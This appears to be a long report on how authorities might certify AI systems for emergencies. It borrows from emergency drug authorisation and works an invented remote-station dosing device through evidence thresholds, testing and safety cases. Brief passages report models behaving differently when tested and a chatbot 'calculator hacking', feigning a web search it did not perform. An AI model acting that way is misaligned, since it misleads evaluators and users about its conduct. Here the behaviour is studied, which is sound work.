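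| Expanded access for one patient | Serious disease, no satisfactory alternative, no access to a trial | Potential benefit justifies the risk; drug probably no riskier than the disease | Doctor, manufacturer, FDA and ethics board | Patient or representative, with a narrow emergency exception | Usually one course of treatment | Doctor reports results and harms |
| US emergency research (50.24) | Life in danger, unsatisfactory treatments, no time for consent | Animal and other preclinical studies support a direct benefit | Ethics board with an outside doctor's agreement; FDA | Not needed beforehand if infeasible; researchers try to reach relatives | Length of the study | Collecting data is the purpose |
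| WHO's MEURI framework | Public health emergency, no proven treatment, no immediate trial | At least laboratory or animal studies; favourable balance of risk and benefit | National authority with scientific and ethics committees | Always, from patient or representative | Limited, until a trial or ordinary care takes over | Monitor patients and share data |
| EU conditional marketing authorisation | Serious or rare disease or public health threat, and an unmet need | Benefits outweigh risks on incomplete clinical data | European Commission on the EMA's advice | As for any medicine | One year, renewable | Complete specified studies |

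The routes differ mainly because they protect different people. Expanded access serves one patient, and the main safeguards are that patient's doctor and consent. An EUA or a conditional authorisation can reach millions of people, so a public body weighs the benefits and risks for all of them. Emergency research serves future patients as well as present ones. Because the present patients cannot consent to that, the rules protect them by requiring an ethics board, an independent committee and a search for relatives. The MEURI framework is meant to help patients now without jeopardising a later trial.

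Permission for the station device would cover future patients who cannot be identified in advance, so it would need both the public judgement of an EUA and the safeguards of emergency research. None of the five routes, as written, fits the device. A broken satellite link is not a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear emergency. Mastroleo and colleagues wrote their criteria for drugs and biological products during declared public health emergencies, and they acknowledge that devices may need separate treatment.

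### What carries over to AI

Each medical route permits unproven treatments only in circumstances defined in advance. An authority could likewise let the station device decide only after the link has been down for a set time, and require it to hand back control when the link returns. But in medicine a person, whether a cabinet secretary or a doctor at the bedside, judges whether those circumstances exist. The station device would have to judge this alone, and software can get it wrong, as when Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" with two healthy pilots aboard. The authority would therefore need separate evidence that the device can detect the emergency.

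An emergency use authorization (EUA) requires that no adequate alternative exist, so it also provides a precedent for comparing an imperfect device with no treatment instead of with a doctor. That comparison is valid only while there is no adequate alternative, and the FDA can revoke an EUA once its criteria no longer apply. By the same reasoning, a reliable second satellite link that keeps a doctor within reach should put the device's permission in doubt.

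The most useful idea for AI certification to borrow is temporary permission in exchange for data, but it is also the easiest to neglect. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research, or 31%. An earlier working paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), cites a later study of drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, in which more than seven in ten such commitments were late by the end of 2020. The FDA approved these drugs outside an emergency, so a company working in a crisis might well do worse.

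AI developers have less excuse for incomplete records, because a device can log every input and decision automatically. But the log will not show what would have happened to a patient if the device had decided differently, and someone still has to follow up to learn which patients survived.

### Where a drug is a poor model

In all five medical routes, a person decides to give the treatment, and often someone can stop it if the patient gets worse. At the stations, the machine decides who gets the drug. The drug itself could be decades old and thoroughly tested, but the machine's judgement about who should get it lacks evidence. Besides the good sample of patients that a drug trial needs, a trial of the device needs a good sample of situations, including broken sensors and patients with two illnesses at once.

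Software errors can also occur together. Suppose two versions of the device are each wrong in 5% of cases on average. The first makes scattered mistakes, about two a year among the 40 patients. The second usually makes none, but each year there is a 5% chance that a bad update makes every copy wrong in every case all year. Both versions average about 1.8 deaths a year. With the first, a year with ten or more mistakes would occur less than once in 10,000 years. With the second, about one year in 20 would have 40 mistakes and an average of six deaths, and a trial run in any other year would detect no mistakes.

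Every dose of a drug can share a flaw too. Every tablet of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug sold in the 1950s, carried the same danger of severe birth defects. But that flaw was present from the beginning, so the right trial could have found it. A software fault can enter after the trial, or have no effect until an unusual input triggers it at every station.

This makes changes after approval harder to manage. Altering a drug's molecule makes it a different drug. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation, contrasts drugs, which are fixed, with AI systems, which change as their developers update them and as new data flow in. An authority could freeze the permitted version of the station device so that it knew which device its evidence described, but this would delay repairs to faults and security holes.

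Bystanders also complicate the comparison with medicine. In medicine, the person who bears most of the risk usually also hopes to benefit. The patient in the ambulance that Waymo's cars delayed for 40 minutes had not chosen to ride in a Waymo car. Emergency research requires a prospect of direct benefit to the people in the study, and a pedestrian in front of an experimental car has no such prospect. The MEURI criteria do cover risks to third parties, but these are usually a secondary concern in medicine. The comparison is therefore strongest for a device that treats a patient, weaker for a car in traffic, and weakest for a weapon, whose purpose is to harm someone other than its user.

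### Whether drug-style approval suits AI at all

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written extensively on the FDA, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because several conditions hold. Regulators can define the product and identify its maker. They know most of the harms to look for and can estimate how often each occurs. They can see whether tests took place, and a company would struggle to sell an unapproved drug widely without anyone noticing.

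Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Companies other than the developer can retrain a model or build it into new software, which changes its risks and makes it unclear whether it is still the same product. They may also lack the expertise, or the access to the model's inner workings, to test it properly. Drug regulators know to check for harms such as liver damage, but nobody has a comparable list of harms to check for in a general-purpose model.

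Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming that the worst harm seen so far is the worst possible. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike drugs, AI models may also learn in training to behave well during tests and differently in use.

They leave open the possibility of approval. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators might be able to detect it. Carpenter also suggests that governments could start with lighter rules, such as registration and reports of harm, and learn from those what a stricter system should test.

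Defenders of approval before sale think its advantages justify the burden. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval scheme for frontier AI and cites the successful use of such schemes by the FDA and by the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The AI Now Institute argues that approval before sale makes the company prove its product safe, so the public doesn't have to prove harm afterwards. Regulators and companies can also agree on measures of success that suit each use. The institute concedes that this approach fits general-purpose models badly because nobody knows all their uses. Its case is strongest for finished products with a particular purpose, which the FDA also examines most closely.

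Most systems that might need emergency authorisation are of that kind. The station device has one maker and one drug, and it can err in two ways, by wrongly giving the drug or wrongly withholding it. It meets most of Carpenter's conditions, but it would stop meeting them if its maker built it on a general-purpose model that another company could change without notice.

The AI Now Institute observes that the FDA has the most power over a company before its product goes on sale, and much less afterwards. When the FDA grants an emergency authorisation, it gives up some of that power early. Large drug companies still have reason to cooperate because they will soon need approval for their next product, but a start-up with a single device may never need another approval. An expiry date gives such a company a reason to return with its data, so Europe's one-year authorisation is a better model for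 this purpose than an American one that continues until somebody ends it.

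## Setting the evidence threshold

An authority that grants temporary permission in exchange for data must still decide how much evidence it needs before the first use. The FDA's emergency standard, that a product "may be effective", does not set a numerical threshold. An authority can calculate one if it can estimate the benefit when the system acts correctly and the harm when it acts wrongly.

### When acting beats waiting

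The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the basic calculation in 1975, for a doctor who must treat or not treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the treatment, B the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is the better choice on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

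which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same threshold in the form 1/(1 + B/H). The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H), so a treatment that does ten times as much good and ten times as much harm has the same threshold.

At the invented stations, the drug cuts the risk of death from 20% to 8% for a patient who needs it, so B is 0.12. It kills 10% of those who do not need it, so H is 0.10. The threshold is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.12), or about 45%. Among 100 patients who each have a 60% chance of needing the drug, treatment saves 7.2 lives and causes 4 deaths. Among 100 who each have a 30% chance, it saves 3.6 lives and causes 7 deaths.

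This treats a death caused by the drug as no worse than a death from withholding it. Many people would disagree, and Djulbegovic and colleagues let the decision-maker multiply the harm by a weight. If an authority counts a death caused by the drug as twice as bad, the station threshold rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.12), or about 63%. The authority should state its weight openly, because otherwise the developer will choose one by deciding when the device gives the drug.

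The threshold also rises if the treatment can fail, a case that *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) adds to the original model. If a faulty needle keeps one in five patients who need the drug from benefiting, and the harm to other patients stays the same, B falls to 0.096 and the threshold rises to 51%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the formula counts the same outcome twice if doctors define a disease by the outcome they are trying to prevent. A developer could make a related mistake by training the station device on records of which untreated patients died. The device would then estimate the chance of death rather than the chance that the patient needs the drug. Even a patient who certainly needs the drug has only a 20% chance of dying without it, so the estimate would never exceed 20%, and a device set to act at 45% would never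 treat anyone. The correct threshold for that device would be about 9%.

### Comparing the device with simpler rules

An authority can use the formula to decide what to do for one patient, but it has to choose a policy for all 40 outages a year, in which 20 patients need the drug and 20 do not. Suppose the device gives the drug to 90% of those who need it (its sensitivity) and to 10% of those who don't (its false-positive rate). Suppose too that station staff could follow a printed card listing a few signs they can check without training, and that this would treat 80% of those who need the drug and 25% of those who don't.

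| Policy during an outage (invented example) | Needy patients treated | Other patients treated | Deaths a year | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Follow the printed card | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Use the device | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Use a perfect device | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

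Treating everybody beats treating nobody because half the patients need the drug, slightly more than the 45% threshold. A manufacturer could sell a box that always gives the drug and truthfully advertise that it saves lives. Comparing the box only with inaction would not reveal that it ignores whether a patient needs the drug. The device has to beat the best simple rule available to the stations, and its advantage shrinks from 2.0 lives a year to about 0.5 when it is compared with the card.

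Whether a device is worth having also depends on how many of the patients need the drug. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended their model to a doctor who can order a test first, and derived two thresholds: one below which the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and one above which the doctor should treat without testing. The device works like such a test. With the station figures, using it is better than treating nobody if more than about 8% of patients need the drug, and better than treating everybody if fewer than about 88% do. An authority that approved it for stations where 50% of patients need the drug would have to redo the calculation before allowing it at a clinic where 5% do.

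According to the same table, each year the authority spends gathering evidence means about 2.0 more deaths if the stations have nothing else, and about 0.5 if they have the card, provided the device is as good as it seems. Issuing the card straight away would therefore let the authority gather evidence for longer with fewer deaths from the delay. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider trade-off. Demanding too much assurance may stifle useful technology and leave society exposed to future shocks, while demanding too little puts the public at risk now.

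### How uncertainty raises the bar

The device's sensitivity may not be exactly 90%, but this uncertainty alone does not change the average number of lives saved. A device that is equally likely to have a sensitivity of 85% or 95% saves as many lives on average as one with a known sensitivity of 90%.

Errors in such estimates rarely go equally in both directions. Developers submit the version that did best in their own tests, partly through luck, and test conditions tend to be easier than those during storms at remote stations. Suppose the device reports a 50% chance that a patient needs the drug when the true chance is 40%. It will give the drug, and for every 100 such patients it will cause about one more death than it prevents. If an authority thinks the reported probabilities could be ten percentage points too high, it can have the device act only above 55%.

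Small trials create another problem for approval. If developers test the device on 20 patients who need the drug and 20 who don't, and it makes two mistakes in each group, its measured accuracy will match the figures assumed in the table. But at the usual 95% confidence level, with each rate considered separately, its sensitivity could be as low as 72% and its false-positive rate as high as 28%. If both were that bad, the device would save about 1.2 lives a year, more than treating everybody would save but fewer than using the card would.

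With 200 patients in each group and the same share of mistakes, the pessimistic values improve to about 86% and 14%, and the device would save at least 1.8 lives a year. So 40 patients are enough to show that the device beats the crude policies, and about 400 are enough to show that it beats a good simple rule whose accuracy is well established. Finding 400 patients would take ten years of outages, but less than three months in shadow mode, where the device runs silently beside the doctors.

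### What failure-free use proves

A device can also fail in ways unrelated to its judgement, such as freezing or delivering ten times the correct dose. These gross malfunctions should be so rare that a certifier sees none during testing. After n uses without a malfunction, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

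If the device malfunctioned in 1% of uses, the chance of seeing no malfunctions in 300 uses would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An authority that has seen 300 uses without a malfunction can therefore conclude with about 95% confidence that the malfunction rate is below 1%.

At 40 outages a year, it takes 7.5 years to reach 300 uses. A single malfunction raises the number needed to about 470, or nearly 12 years. A significant software update arguably resets the count to zero, since the clean record belongs to the old version. The authority also can't require this evidence before first permitting a device, because only a permitted device can act in a real outage.

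A lower confidence level shortens the wait. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, 69 uses without a malfunction would be enough, but a device with a true malfunction rate of 1% would have an even chance of passing.

### Driverless mileage, then and now

Kalra and Paddock, of the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. At the time, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. To measure such a death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Google's cars had by then driven only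 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, nearly always with a trained person at the wheel. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Human drivers have enough crashes of that severity to make the comparison statistically reliable. Fatal crashes are rarer, and Waymo acknowledged at 220.6 million miles that it had not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

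Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They excluded duplicate reports and crashes too minor for a person to report to the police. That left Waymo with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

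These figures are good evidence about ordinary driving in those cities. Analysts cautioned that the cars covered only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's totals combine several versions of its software. Topcu and colleagues note that an argument for a system's safety holds only in the context it was made for. A blackout is a different context, so a certifier would have learned little about the one in San Francisco from millions more miles driven under working traffic lights. The worst reported harm there was the delay to emergency services, which does not appear in crash tables.

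Waymo uses a safety case to decide, before each release, whether its cars are safe enough. It later uses its crash record to check whether that decision was sound, but does not treat the record as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### Rates too low to measure

Some systems need failure rates so low that no practical amount of testing can confirm them. Airliner designers aim for at most about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with ten thousand machines running continuously.

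Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, made this argument about software in a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected a popular workaround, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and a vote among the versions controls the aircraft. The calculated failure rate becomes tiny only if the versions fail independently, and showing that they do is as hard as measuring the tiny rate itself. An applicant who multiplies two small probabilities to reach a very small one also assumes independence.

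The usual response is to combine testing with other grounds for confidence, such as a simple design or a strict inspection of the code. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor expresses those grounds as a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates it with test results. But an optimistic prior can affect the conclusion more than the test results do, and applicants have an obvious motive to choose one. Bev Littlewood and colleagues at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference to limit this effect. The assessor states only the part of the belief that they can defend, and the calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with it.

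Suppose the assessor of the station device is 80% sure, from inspecting its design, that it malfunctions in at most 0.1% of uses. The least favourable assumption is that the rate is exactly 0.1% with probability 80% and only just above 1% with probability 20%. After n clean uses, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no more than 1% is at least

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ).

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after 173 uses, or a little over four years of outages instead of 7.5. An assessor who was only 50% sure to begin with would need 326 uses, more than the rule of three requires. So the inspection shortens the wait only if it gives strong reasons for confidence, and someone other than the applicant should judge whether it does.

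### Faults that strike every copy at once

The rule of three assumes that each use is an independent trial, but a bad update affects many uses at once. The stations would have six deaths in a year with such an update, compared with four with no device.

If such a year came once in twenty, the device would still save about 1.8 lives a year on average, more than the card. The card becomes the better policy once the chance of a bad year exceeds about 14%. The authority would need 21 years without a bad year to say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 14%, because evidence about bad years accumulates by the year and not by the patient. After ten such years, and 400 clean uses, it could say only that the chance is below 26%.

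Adding stations would not help, because they would all run the same software. A bad update would affect all of them in the same year, so more stations would mean more deaths. An authority should therefore ask for a larger advantage over the card than it would based on patient-by-patient figures alone, or for separate evidence about how the developer checks updates and how quickly anyone would notice a bad one. If staff caught the fault within a month, it would do about a twelfth of the damage it would do over a full year.

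Whether to add a further penalty because the deaths would come together is a value judgment. One view is that twenty deaths in one year are no worse than one death a year for twenty years. An authority might still give more weight to deaths that come together, since a disaster can destroy trust in devices that work. If it tripled the weight of the loss in a bad year, a one-in-twenty chance of such a year would be enough to make the card the better choice.

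### The threshold for automated defibrillators

Automated external defibrillators, found in many airports and gyms, have made life-or-death medical decisions without a clinician for decades. The device reads the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and decides whether a shock is appropriate. On most models, a bystander presses a button to deliver the shock, but the device allows this only if it has recognised a suitable rhythm.

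In 1997 the American Heart Association published performance goals for these decisions. Developers test the software on a library of recorded heart rhythms, with a minimum number of recordings of each kind. The last column gives the lowest true accuracy compatible with a result that just meets the goal, at 90% confidence.

| Heart rhythm | Correct decision | Minimum recordings | Goal | Lower confidence limit |
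|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ventricular fibrillation (chaotic quivering that pumps no blood) | Shock | 200 | Over 90% correct | 87% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (a dangerously fast beat) | Shock | 50 | Over 75% correct | 67% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | 100 | Over 99% correct | 97% |
| Other rhythms that need no shock, such as atrial fibrillation | No shock | 30 | Over 95% correct | 88% |
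| Asystole (no electrical activity) | No shock | 100 | Over 95% correct | 92% |

The association asked developers only to report their results on at least 25 recordings each of fine ventricular fibrillation and slower kinds of ventricular tachycardia, where the benefit of a shock is less certain.

The goals are stricter about needless shocks than about missed ones, even though untreated ventricular fibrillation usually kills. One likely reason is that if the machine misses the rhythm, the rescuer can continue chest compressions until it checks again a couple of minutes later, whereas a shock delivered to a healthy heart can't be taken back. The station device gives a single dose and has no second chance to catch a missed case, so its developers should not simply borrow the numbers. By the device's own figures, the two errors do about equal harm. Treating one more in twenty of the patients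 who need the dose would save 0.12 lives a year, and wrongly treating one fewer of those who don't would save 0.10.

An authority can borrow the format of these goals. They set a separate target for each situation, so a developer can't use good results on thousands of easy, normal rhythms to hide poor results on a dangerous one. They also set the sample sizes in advance, and those are small enough for a company to meet.

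The current international standard for defibrillators, IEC 60601-2-4, sets similar minimums of more than 90% for ventricular fibrillation, more than 75% for ventricular tachycardia and more than 95% for rhythms that need no shock. Regulators now want more than accurate decisions. In 2015 the FDA ordered makers of these machines to obtain full premarket approval, its most demanding route for devices. Previously, they only had to show that a new model was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA had received about 72,000 failure reports in just under a decade, and recalls had affected more than two million machines. Many of the problems came from design, manufacturing and purchased components. European law puts automated defibrillators in its highest risk class because the machine's own diagnosis largely determines the treatment, as it does with the station device.

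### Better than nothing, or as good as a doctor

All the station figures so far compare the device with what the patients would otherwise get. Regulators often ask instead whether a machine is as good as a competent person, as in the UN draft for cars. The choice of comparison can decide whether a device is certified.

Suppose a competent doctor would treat 97% of the patients who need the drug and 3% of those who don't. Over the 40 outages, a doctor would save about 2.3 lives a year and the device 2.0, so the device fails the human standard. But no doctor is available during the outages. If the authority rejects the device and the stations have nothing else, the 2.0 lives a year it would have saved are lost. This is the best argument for comparing a system with the available alternative, and it is hard to rebut for the patients in those 40 outages.

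Supporters of this comparison add that people judge machines more harshly than each other. Jonathan Adkins, head of GHSA, an association of American state road-safety officials, complained in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more injuries than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo profits from early release, but the same reasoning applies to what is lost through delay at the stations.

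The human standard is also hard to define. Rivera and Dietrich (2020), in *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, observe that pilots vary widely in ability, so it is unclear which pilot a machine has to match. They favour a framework that would accept an imperfect system if it is safer than the available human options. In driving, the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and a headline in Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low". Before releasing its software, Waymo also compares it with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the hazard. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. An authority may therefore prefer a standard that it can test in simulation but cannot check against real crash rates.

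Even so, there is a strong case for requiring systems to perform as well as humans. If the bar depends on the alternative, it is lowest where services are worst. A poor district without doctors could receive a device that a rich one would reject, and having the device could then become a reason not to send a doctor. Comparison with the alternative also assumes that the people at risk are the people who benefit. A passenger may prefer an imperfect driverless car to being stranded, but for a pedestrian the alternative is that the car isn't on the road. The pedestrian can reasonably insist that any car on the road drive at least as well as a careful person.

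A device may also act when a doctor is available because it wrongly detects that the link is down. How much this matters depends on how good the device is. The station device performs almost as well as a doctor, so it would have to take over wrongly in about 250 of the other 1,960 emergencies each year before it did more harm than good. The box that gives everybody the drug is far worse than a doctor, and nine wrongful takeovers a year would cancel its entire benefit.

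An authority can use both comparisons. For patients who would otherwise have no doctor, the device should have to beat the best alternative the stations could realistically provide, including the card. For bystanders, and for patients whose doctor is still on the line, it should have to match a competent human or be unable to act.

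## Testing behaviour in emergencies that rarely happen

The station device looked worth permitting on the assumption that it would treat 90% of the patients who needed the drug and only 10% of those who didn't. Somebody has to measure those rates. Link failures happen only 40 times a year, often in bad weather, with no doctor watching. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from situations that only resemble an outage, and much of the assessor's work is finding out how closely they resemble one. Assessors usually start with paper-based methods and work towards tests that involve patients.

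### Listing what could go wrong

A hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, comes first because testers use it to decide what to look for. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out the University of York's method for autonomous systems. Engineers describe how the system interacts with its surroundings, analyse the decisions it makes, identify the scenarios in which a decision would be hazardous, and check the list of scenarios.

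The station device makes one decision, but that decision can go wrong in many ways. The link may come back for ten seconds, long enough for a doctor to order a dose that the device is already giving. A sensor may slip on a cold, wet hand. With two patients in the room, staff may attach the sensor to one and the needle to the other. A test that measures only how often the device judges patients correctly would miss all of these failures.

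Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, but two teams working separately can estimate how many are missing. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, then the second team found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 60% of all hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss hazards that are hard to imagine.

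### Simulation and how far to trust it

A simulator can run 10,000 outages overnight, as many as the stations would have in 250 years. This helps only if the simulated patients, sensors and storms behave like real ones.

A good check is to record a prediction and compare it with what happens. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this for OpenAI's chatbots. They took real past conversations, removed the final reply and had the unreleased model write a new one. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and finalised their forecasts before looking at the rates after release. Across several releases, the simulations predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The worst forecast for the newest model was too low by a factor of 21. It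 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran the released model through the simulator again, this time on conversations from its own period of use. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real computing environments. Without those differences, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. An assessor can run the same check at the stations by simulating last year's actual outages. If the simulator gets those wrong, the fault lies in the simulator, not in the choice of scenarios.

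Testers can also check whether an informed judge can tell real records from simulated ones. When OpenAI's team simulated coding sessions, a judging model at first mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the simulator better information, including a copy of the code from that time, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Station doctors could judge simulated patients in the same way, though a judge may overlook a difference that matters to the device.

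### Fault injection and staged trials

In fault injection, engineers cause faults deliberately and watch how the system responds. They might unplug a sensor halfway through a reading, run the battery down, or make the link drop and return every four seconds. This is the quickest way to test whether the device recognises an outage, because a team can stage as many link failures in an afternoon as the stations have in a year. By the rule of three, if the device handled 300 staged failures without a mistake, its error rate for that kind of failure would be below about 1%.

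A link that an engineer cuts cleanly may behave differently from one that fades in a storm, or one that still registers as connected when nobody can hear the doctor on the other end. Replaying recorded signals from past failures is more realistic. Faults also need testing in combination. With twelve faults, a team can test all 66 pairs, but would test only the most likely of the 220 groups of three, such as losing the link, the heating and the mains power in a storm.

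Staged trials test the staff as well as the device. Station staff treat an actor or a dummy at night, without warning, with salt water in the syringe. Testers watch whether the staff attach the sensors properly and what they do when they disagree with the device. A later trial could station a doctor on site for the storm season, so that the device acts in real outages with someone there to stop it. This trial would produce few cases. If 20 stations had equal numbers of outages, a doctor at one of them would see two a year.

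### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the device silently records what it would have done in the 1,960 emergencies a year when a doctor is in charge. Collecting 300 real cases this way takes about eight weeks, while collecting them during outages would take 7.5 years.

Scoring the device against the doctors' decisions is easy, but doctors make mistakes too. If they treat 97% of the patients who need the drug and 3% of those who don't, and their mistakes are unrelated to the device's, a device with a true sensitivity of 90% will appear to have a sensitivity of about 88%. The doctors' mistakes can also make the device look better than it is. If it was trained on the same doctors' decisions, it may have learned their mistakes, and every shared mistake would count as a success. Scoring both the device and the doctors against the diagnosis the patient later receives in hospital is better. Where that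 diagnosis is missing, independent doctors can review the cases where the device and the doctor disagreed, about 37 in 300 on these figures, along with a random sample of those where they agreed.

A doctor on the line may also tell staff to warm the patient's hand or reattach a sensor, which gives the device a cleaner signal than it would get in an outage. The assessor can correct for this by scoring only the decision the device would have reached from readings taken before the doctor's first instruction. Shadow mode can't test the needle or how staff react when the device acts, because the device never acts in that mode.

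### Testing whether outages are different

Storms and power cuts that break the link may also bring different patients and worse readings. The assessor can test for this directly by having the device record silently during outages too, before anyone permits it to act, and comparing its accuracy in outages with its accuracy in other emergencies. This test is worth doing but slow. If the device is right in 90% of 300 shadow cases from other emergencies, a year with 40 outages gives only about a 40% chance of detecting a fall to 80% accuracy during outages. For an 80% chance, the assessor would need roughly 150 outages, which would take nearly four years.

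A faster approach is to compare the readings instead of the results. The assessor gives a simple program pairs of records, one from an outage and one from an ordinary emergency, with the state of the link removed, and has it identify the outage in each pair. If the program is right about half the time, the assessor has found no difference in the device's readings. At 80% accuracy, the assessor can find out which readings revealed the outages.

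In the invented example, the answer is the weather. Storms account for 10% of the shadow cases but 60% of the outages.

| Weather (invented example) | Shadow cases | Device correct | Share of outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 270 | 249 (92%) | 40% |
| Storm | 30 | 21 (70%) | 60% |

The device is right in 270 of 300 cases, the 90% everyone hoped for. Weighted by the share of outages that happen in each kind of weather, its accuracy is 0.4 × 92% + 0.6 × 70%, or about 79%. If it is equally accurate for patients who need the drug and patients who don't, it would save about 1.5 lives a year instead of 2.0, barely more than the printed card's 1.4.

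In storms the device does worse than the card, provided staff can read the card's signs as well as they can on a calm day. On these figures, the best policy is to use the device in fair-weather outages and the card in storms, which would save about 1.7 lives a year. Thirty storm cases are too few to be sure of this, because they are consistent with a true accuracy for the device of anywhere from about 51% to 85%. A full year in shadow mode would provide about 196 storm cases.

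The weighting assumes that a storm with a working link is like a storm without one. The 40 outages a year are too few to measure accuracy well, but they can expose a large mistake in that assumption. At 79% accuracy, the device should be right in about 32 of them. If it were right in 25 or fewer, outages would probably differ from normal operation in something besides the weather.

### Proof for small components

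For a few simple parts, engineers can replace sampling with proof. The station device might have a lock that releases the syringe based on four signals: whether the link is up, down or uncertain; whether the waiting time has passed; whether the patient has already had a dose; and whether someone has pressed stop. Engineers can check all 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations and show that the lock opens in exactly one, when the link is down, the wait is over, the patient has not had a dose and nobody has pressed stop. For larger components, software called a model checker checks every state the component can reach.

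Such a proof covers the lock as its designers described it. A faulty modem could report that the link is down when it is up, and the lock would then open as designed but at the wrong time, so testers still have to use fault injection on the modem. Proof is also little help with the device's medical judgement, because nobody can specify exactly which sensor readings show that a patient needs the drug.

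### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. In the York method, the top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one for operation inside the conditions the designers defined and one for operation outside them. The method's eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, a concept of safe operation, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation out of context, and verification. Version 1.1 (July 2026) revised the verification stage. Hawkins and colleagues also mark where a developer must separately justify confidence in something the case relies on, such as the completeness of the hazard list. Similarly, the last column of the table below states what could still make each claim false.

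| Claim (invented example) | Argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device gives the drug only when no doctor is reachable | The lock opens in one of 24 combinations | Check of all 24; 300 staged link failures without a mistake | The modem may fail in a way nobody staged |
| In fair-weather outages, the device saves more lives than the card | It needs to be right in more than 78% of cases, and fair-weather shadow cases resemble fair-weather outages | 249 of 270 correct, so probably at least 88% | Power cuts cause some of these outages and may also disable lights or sensors |
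| In a storm, the device withholds the drug and directs staff to the card | The device recognises storms and withholds when unsure | Trials with iced and disconnected weather sensors | A storm may begin while the device is assessing a patient |

Developers can easily neglect the third claim, which concerns operation outside the permitted conditions, because tests of normal use don't cover it. The assessor can use the doubts to decide what to ask for next. For example, the developer could address the doubt in the second row by repeating the shadow trial with the station's mains power switched off.

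The written case still needs a definition of "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied one, and they leave safety management after release to other guidance. Here the definition is the threshold the authority has already set, which is that the device must outperform the card.

### Agents whose actions nobody can list

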